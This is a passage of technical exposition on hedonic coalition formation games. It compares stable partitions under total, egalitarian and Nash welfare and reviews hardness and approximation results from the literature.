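In symmetric additive games, the partition with the highest total utility is Nash stable, but a nearly optimal partition may satisfy none of the four single-agent stability notions. Nash welfare gives a weaker guarantee, but it also holds for approximate optima. Pagano and Schlenga prove that if the highest possible Nash welfare is positive, every partition within a finite factor of it is contractually Nash stable.

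A partition within a finite factor of a positive optimum has positive Nash welfare, so every agent in it has positive utility. Each agent must therefore value at least one companion positively. By symmetry, that companion also values the agent and would lose utility if the agent left, so it vetoes the move and no agent can leave.

The proof uses only the fact that everyone has positive utility, so it also applies to any partition within a finite factor of a positive egalitarian optimum. It does depend on symmetry, because without symmetry an agent can get positive utility from others who gain nothing from its presence.

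It also depends on additive utilities. Suppose utilities are fractional. Agents a, b and c value each other at 1, and each of them and i value each other at 0.1. Agents k and l value each other at 1, as do i and k. In the partition {a, b, c, i}, {k, l}, everyone has positive utility. But i would raise its utility from 0.075 to 1/3 by joining k and l, and a, b and c would let it leave because their utilities would rise from 0.525 to 2/3.

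Even where the guarantee holds, the partition can be far from optimal. In the earlier game in which ten agents all value each other at 1, the partition into five pairs is contractually Nash stable but reaches only a ninth of the optimum on all three measures.

The guarantee also fails if the optimum is zero, which a single agent can cause. Suppose nine agents are mutual friends and a tenth likes nobody. Every individually rational partition gives the tenth agent a utility of 0 and therefore has a Nash welfare of 0. Keeping everyone apart then counts as optimal, although any two of the nine would gain by pairing up. Egalitarian welfare has the same defect. Pagano and Schlenga suggest leaving agents who like nobody out of the calculation.

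### When someone can walk away from a partner

Contractual Nash stability lets members of a coalition veto another member's departure. In the opening game, from Pagano and Schlenga, the partition with the highest Nash welfare is {a, c}, {b, d}. Agent b would gain by joining a and c, who would both welcome b, so the partition is not individually stable. Only d would object, because it would be left alone.

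In this game, {a, b, c}, {d} is the only individually stable partition, the only Nash stable one and the only core stable one. For all three notions, the price of stability is 1 for total utility but infinite for egalitarian and Nash welfare, because the stable partition scores 0 on both.

Changing the welfare measure doesn't change what agents want or which moves they can make, so it cannot make an unstable partition stable. If d can refuse to release b, both partitions are stable and a planner can choose the one that leaves nobody out, although a, b and c would all prefer to be together.

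In enemies-first games where newcomers need the coalition's consent, a partition that maximizes Nash welfare at a positive value can be destabilized only by an agent leaving its only partner. Pagano and Schlenga show that any other move that benefits the mover and is accepted by the new coalition raises Nash welfare, provided that it was positive to begin with. Suppose {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} are triangles of friends, and agent 3 is also friends with 4, 5 and 6. If agent 3 switches triangles, the utilities of four agents rise from 2 to 3 and those of the other two fall from 2 to 1. Nash welfare rises from 2 to 2.08, but egalitarian welfare falls from 2 to 1.

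Nash welfare thus gives weight to the worst off without giving them priority. In this game, the Nash optimum is individually stable, unlike the egalitarian optimum.

### The right to enter

With modified fractional utilities, whether Nash stability or the core gives higher welfare can depend on how welfare is measured. Suppose a and b value each other at 2, b and c value each other at 1, and a and c value each other at 0.

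| Partition | Utilities of a, b, c | Total | Lowest | Nash stable | Core stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c} | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 0 | no | yes |
| {a, b, c} | 1, 3/2, 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 | yes | no |

The core contains the partition with the highest total welfare, and the Nash stable partition is the one with the highest egalitarian welfare. No other partition is stable in either sense. Agent c gets positive utility only if it can join b without a's permission.

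In *On the Performance of Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games*, Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2019) calculate the prices of anarchy and stability for egalitarian welfare. The table compares these prices with those for total utility when values are symmetric and non-negative.

| Stability notion | Total: price of anarchy | Total: price of stability | Lowest utility: price of anarchy | Lowest utility: price of stability |
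|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | n − 1 | n − 1 | n − 1 | n − 1 |
| Core | 2 | 2 | unbounded | unbounded |
| Strong Nash, values 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | at least (n − 1)/4, at most n − 1 | 1 on bipartite graphs, open in general |

The upper bound for Nash stability is the same in both cases because the earlier argument applies to each agent separately. Every agent gets at least 1/(n − 1) of its own maximum, which also bounds the loss in Nash welfare.

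Free entry can still hurt the worst off. In a ten-agent example from Monaco and colleagues, a hub is linked to five agents, each link with value 10. Four of the five also have one friend each, with value 1, who is linked to no one else. If the hub pairs with the fifth agent and the other four pair with their friends, everyone gets at least 1. But the other four agents linked to the hub would each get at least 10/9 in any coalition with it, so they join it, and their friends follow. Only the grand coalition is Nash stable, and it gives those friends 1/9 each. If coalitions could refuse newcomers, the five pairs would be individually stable, because the hub's partner would keep the others out.

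A veto on entry therefore protects the worst-off agents in this game, whereas in the three-agent game it lets a and b exclude c.

Letting groups deviate removes most of the loss in total utility when values are 0 or 1, but not the loss to the worst off. In the earlier game with a clique of ten, their ten outside friends and a hub, the strong Nash stable partition puts the hub with the outsiders, who get 1/10 each. Pairing each clique member with its outside friend and adding the hub to one pair would give everyone at least 1/2. The loss is a factor of 5, although the total falls by less than half. (Monaco and colleagues state the general ratio as (n + 1)/4, but the outsiders' utility in their construction gives (n − 1)/4.)

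The best strong Nash stable partition does much better on bipartite graphs, reaching the highest possible egalitarian welfare. Monaco and colleagues show that an optimal partition can be split into stars without lowering the lowest utility. An outer agent then gains only by moving to a star that, even after the move, is smaller than the one it left. Everyone in the new star has higher utility than the mover had before, so the lowest utility cannot fall. They prove the same result for graphs in which nobody has more than two friends, and leave the question open for other graphs.

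### Stable partitions among friends and enemies

The choice of measure also matters when a game has several stable partitions. The earlier friends-first game with ten agents in a line, where a friend is worth 10 and an enemy −1, has at least two:

- The grand coalition has a total utility of 108, but the two agents at the ends get only 2 each.
- Five pairs of neighbours have a total of 100, and everyone gets 10.

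Both partitions are Nash stable and in the strict core. The pairs have the highest possible egalitarian welfare, because an agent at the end of the line has only one friend and can never get more than 10. Here a planner can protect the worst off without giving up stability, but total utility is 8 units lower.

Elkind and colleagues study how to maximise egalitarian welfare in such games without requiring stability. For friends-first preferences, they place all agents linked by a chain of friendships in the same coalition. An agent with at least two friends then gets at least 2n − (n − 3) = n + 3. If the agent with the fewest friends has two, the optimum is at most 2n, so this partition achieves more than half the optimum. The guaranteed fraction is higher if that agent has more friends.

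When friendship is mutual, the Top Covering Algorithm also finds this partition, so the partition is in the strict core. A partition in these games can therefore be both stable and good for the worst off if everyone has at least two friends. If someone has only one friend, the guarantee drops to 2/n of the optimum, as with the grand coalition on the line.

Elkind and colleagues give a more careful algorithm for mutual friendships that always achieves more than half of the egalitarian optimum. It first places each agent who has only one friend with that friend, then spreads other agents who depend on the same people as evenly as possible among these coalitions. If friendship is not mutual, a lottery between two partitions gives every agent an expected utility of more than half the optimum, but some agents may still do badly once the lottery is drawn.

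### Computing fairer partitions

In fractional games with symmetric values of 0 or 1, Aziz and colleagues prove that maximising egalitarian or Nash welfare is NP-hard, as it is for total utility. They also give an efficient algorithm that achieves at least a third of the highest egalitarian welfare. It pairs as many friends as possible and spreads the remaining agents evenly among pairs that contain a friend of theirs.

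For enemies-first preferences, one simple algorithm approximates both egalitarian and Nash welfare. Every acceptable coalition is a clique of mutual friends, and any clique of two or more can be split into pairs and at most one triangle. So if some partition gives everyone positive utility, the agents can also be divided into pairs and triangles of friends. An efficient algorithm by Hell and Kirkpatrick finds such a division or shows that none exists. The division gives every agent a utility of at least 1, and no agent can get more than n − 1, so both welfare measures are within a factor of n − 1 of their optimum. If all friendships are mutual, the division is also contractually Nash stable.

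For egalitarian welfare, the n^(1−ε) barrier makes this factor close to the best possible. Elkind and colleagues derive the barrier from the hardness of dividing a graph into few cliques, since the smallest clique can be large only if there are few cliques. If no three agents are all friends with one another, however, a matching algorithm finds an optimal partition quickly.

For Nash welfare, the gap between algorithms and hardness results is much wider. Finding the optimum is NP-hard even in symmetric enemies-first games. Pagano and Schlenga show that in general additive games, approximating it within a factor smaller than 1.0000759 is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, this rules out an efficient algorithm that guarantees more than about 99.992% of the optimum, but it leaves open whether one could guarantee half.

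For friends-first preferences with mutual friendship, Pagano and Schlenga achieve a factor of 2n. Their algorithm again starts with pairs and triangles, then lets some agents move as long as nobody ends up without a friend. In the resulting partition, any agent with utility below n/2 is in a large star whose centre is its only friend in the whole game. The optimum must also keep all such agents with that centre, so it cannot give them more. Everyone else has at least n/2, and nobody can have more than n², which gives the factor of 2n. Elkind and colleagues prove that maximising egalitarian welfare is NP-hard for these preferences, but whether the same holds for Nash welfare is open.

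Limits on the number of coalitions can make even a rough approximation of Nash welfare impossible. In enemies-first games with at most three coalitions, deciding whether everyone can have positive utility is already NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee any finite factor unless P = NP. With at most two coalitions, the optimum is easy to find. If the agents cannot all be together, the best division makes the two coalitions as unequal as possible without leaving anyone alone. (The procedure that Pagano and Schlenga publish omits this last condition, and in the opening game it would leave d alone.)
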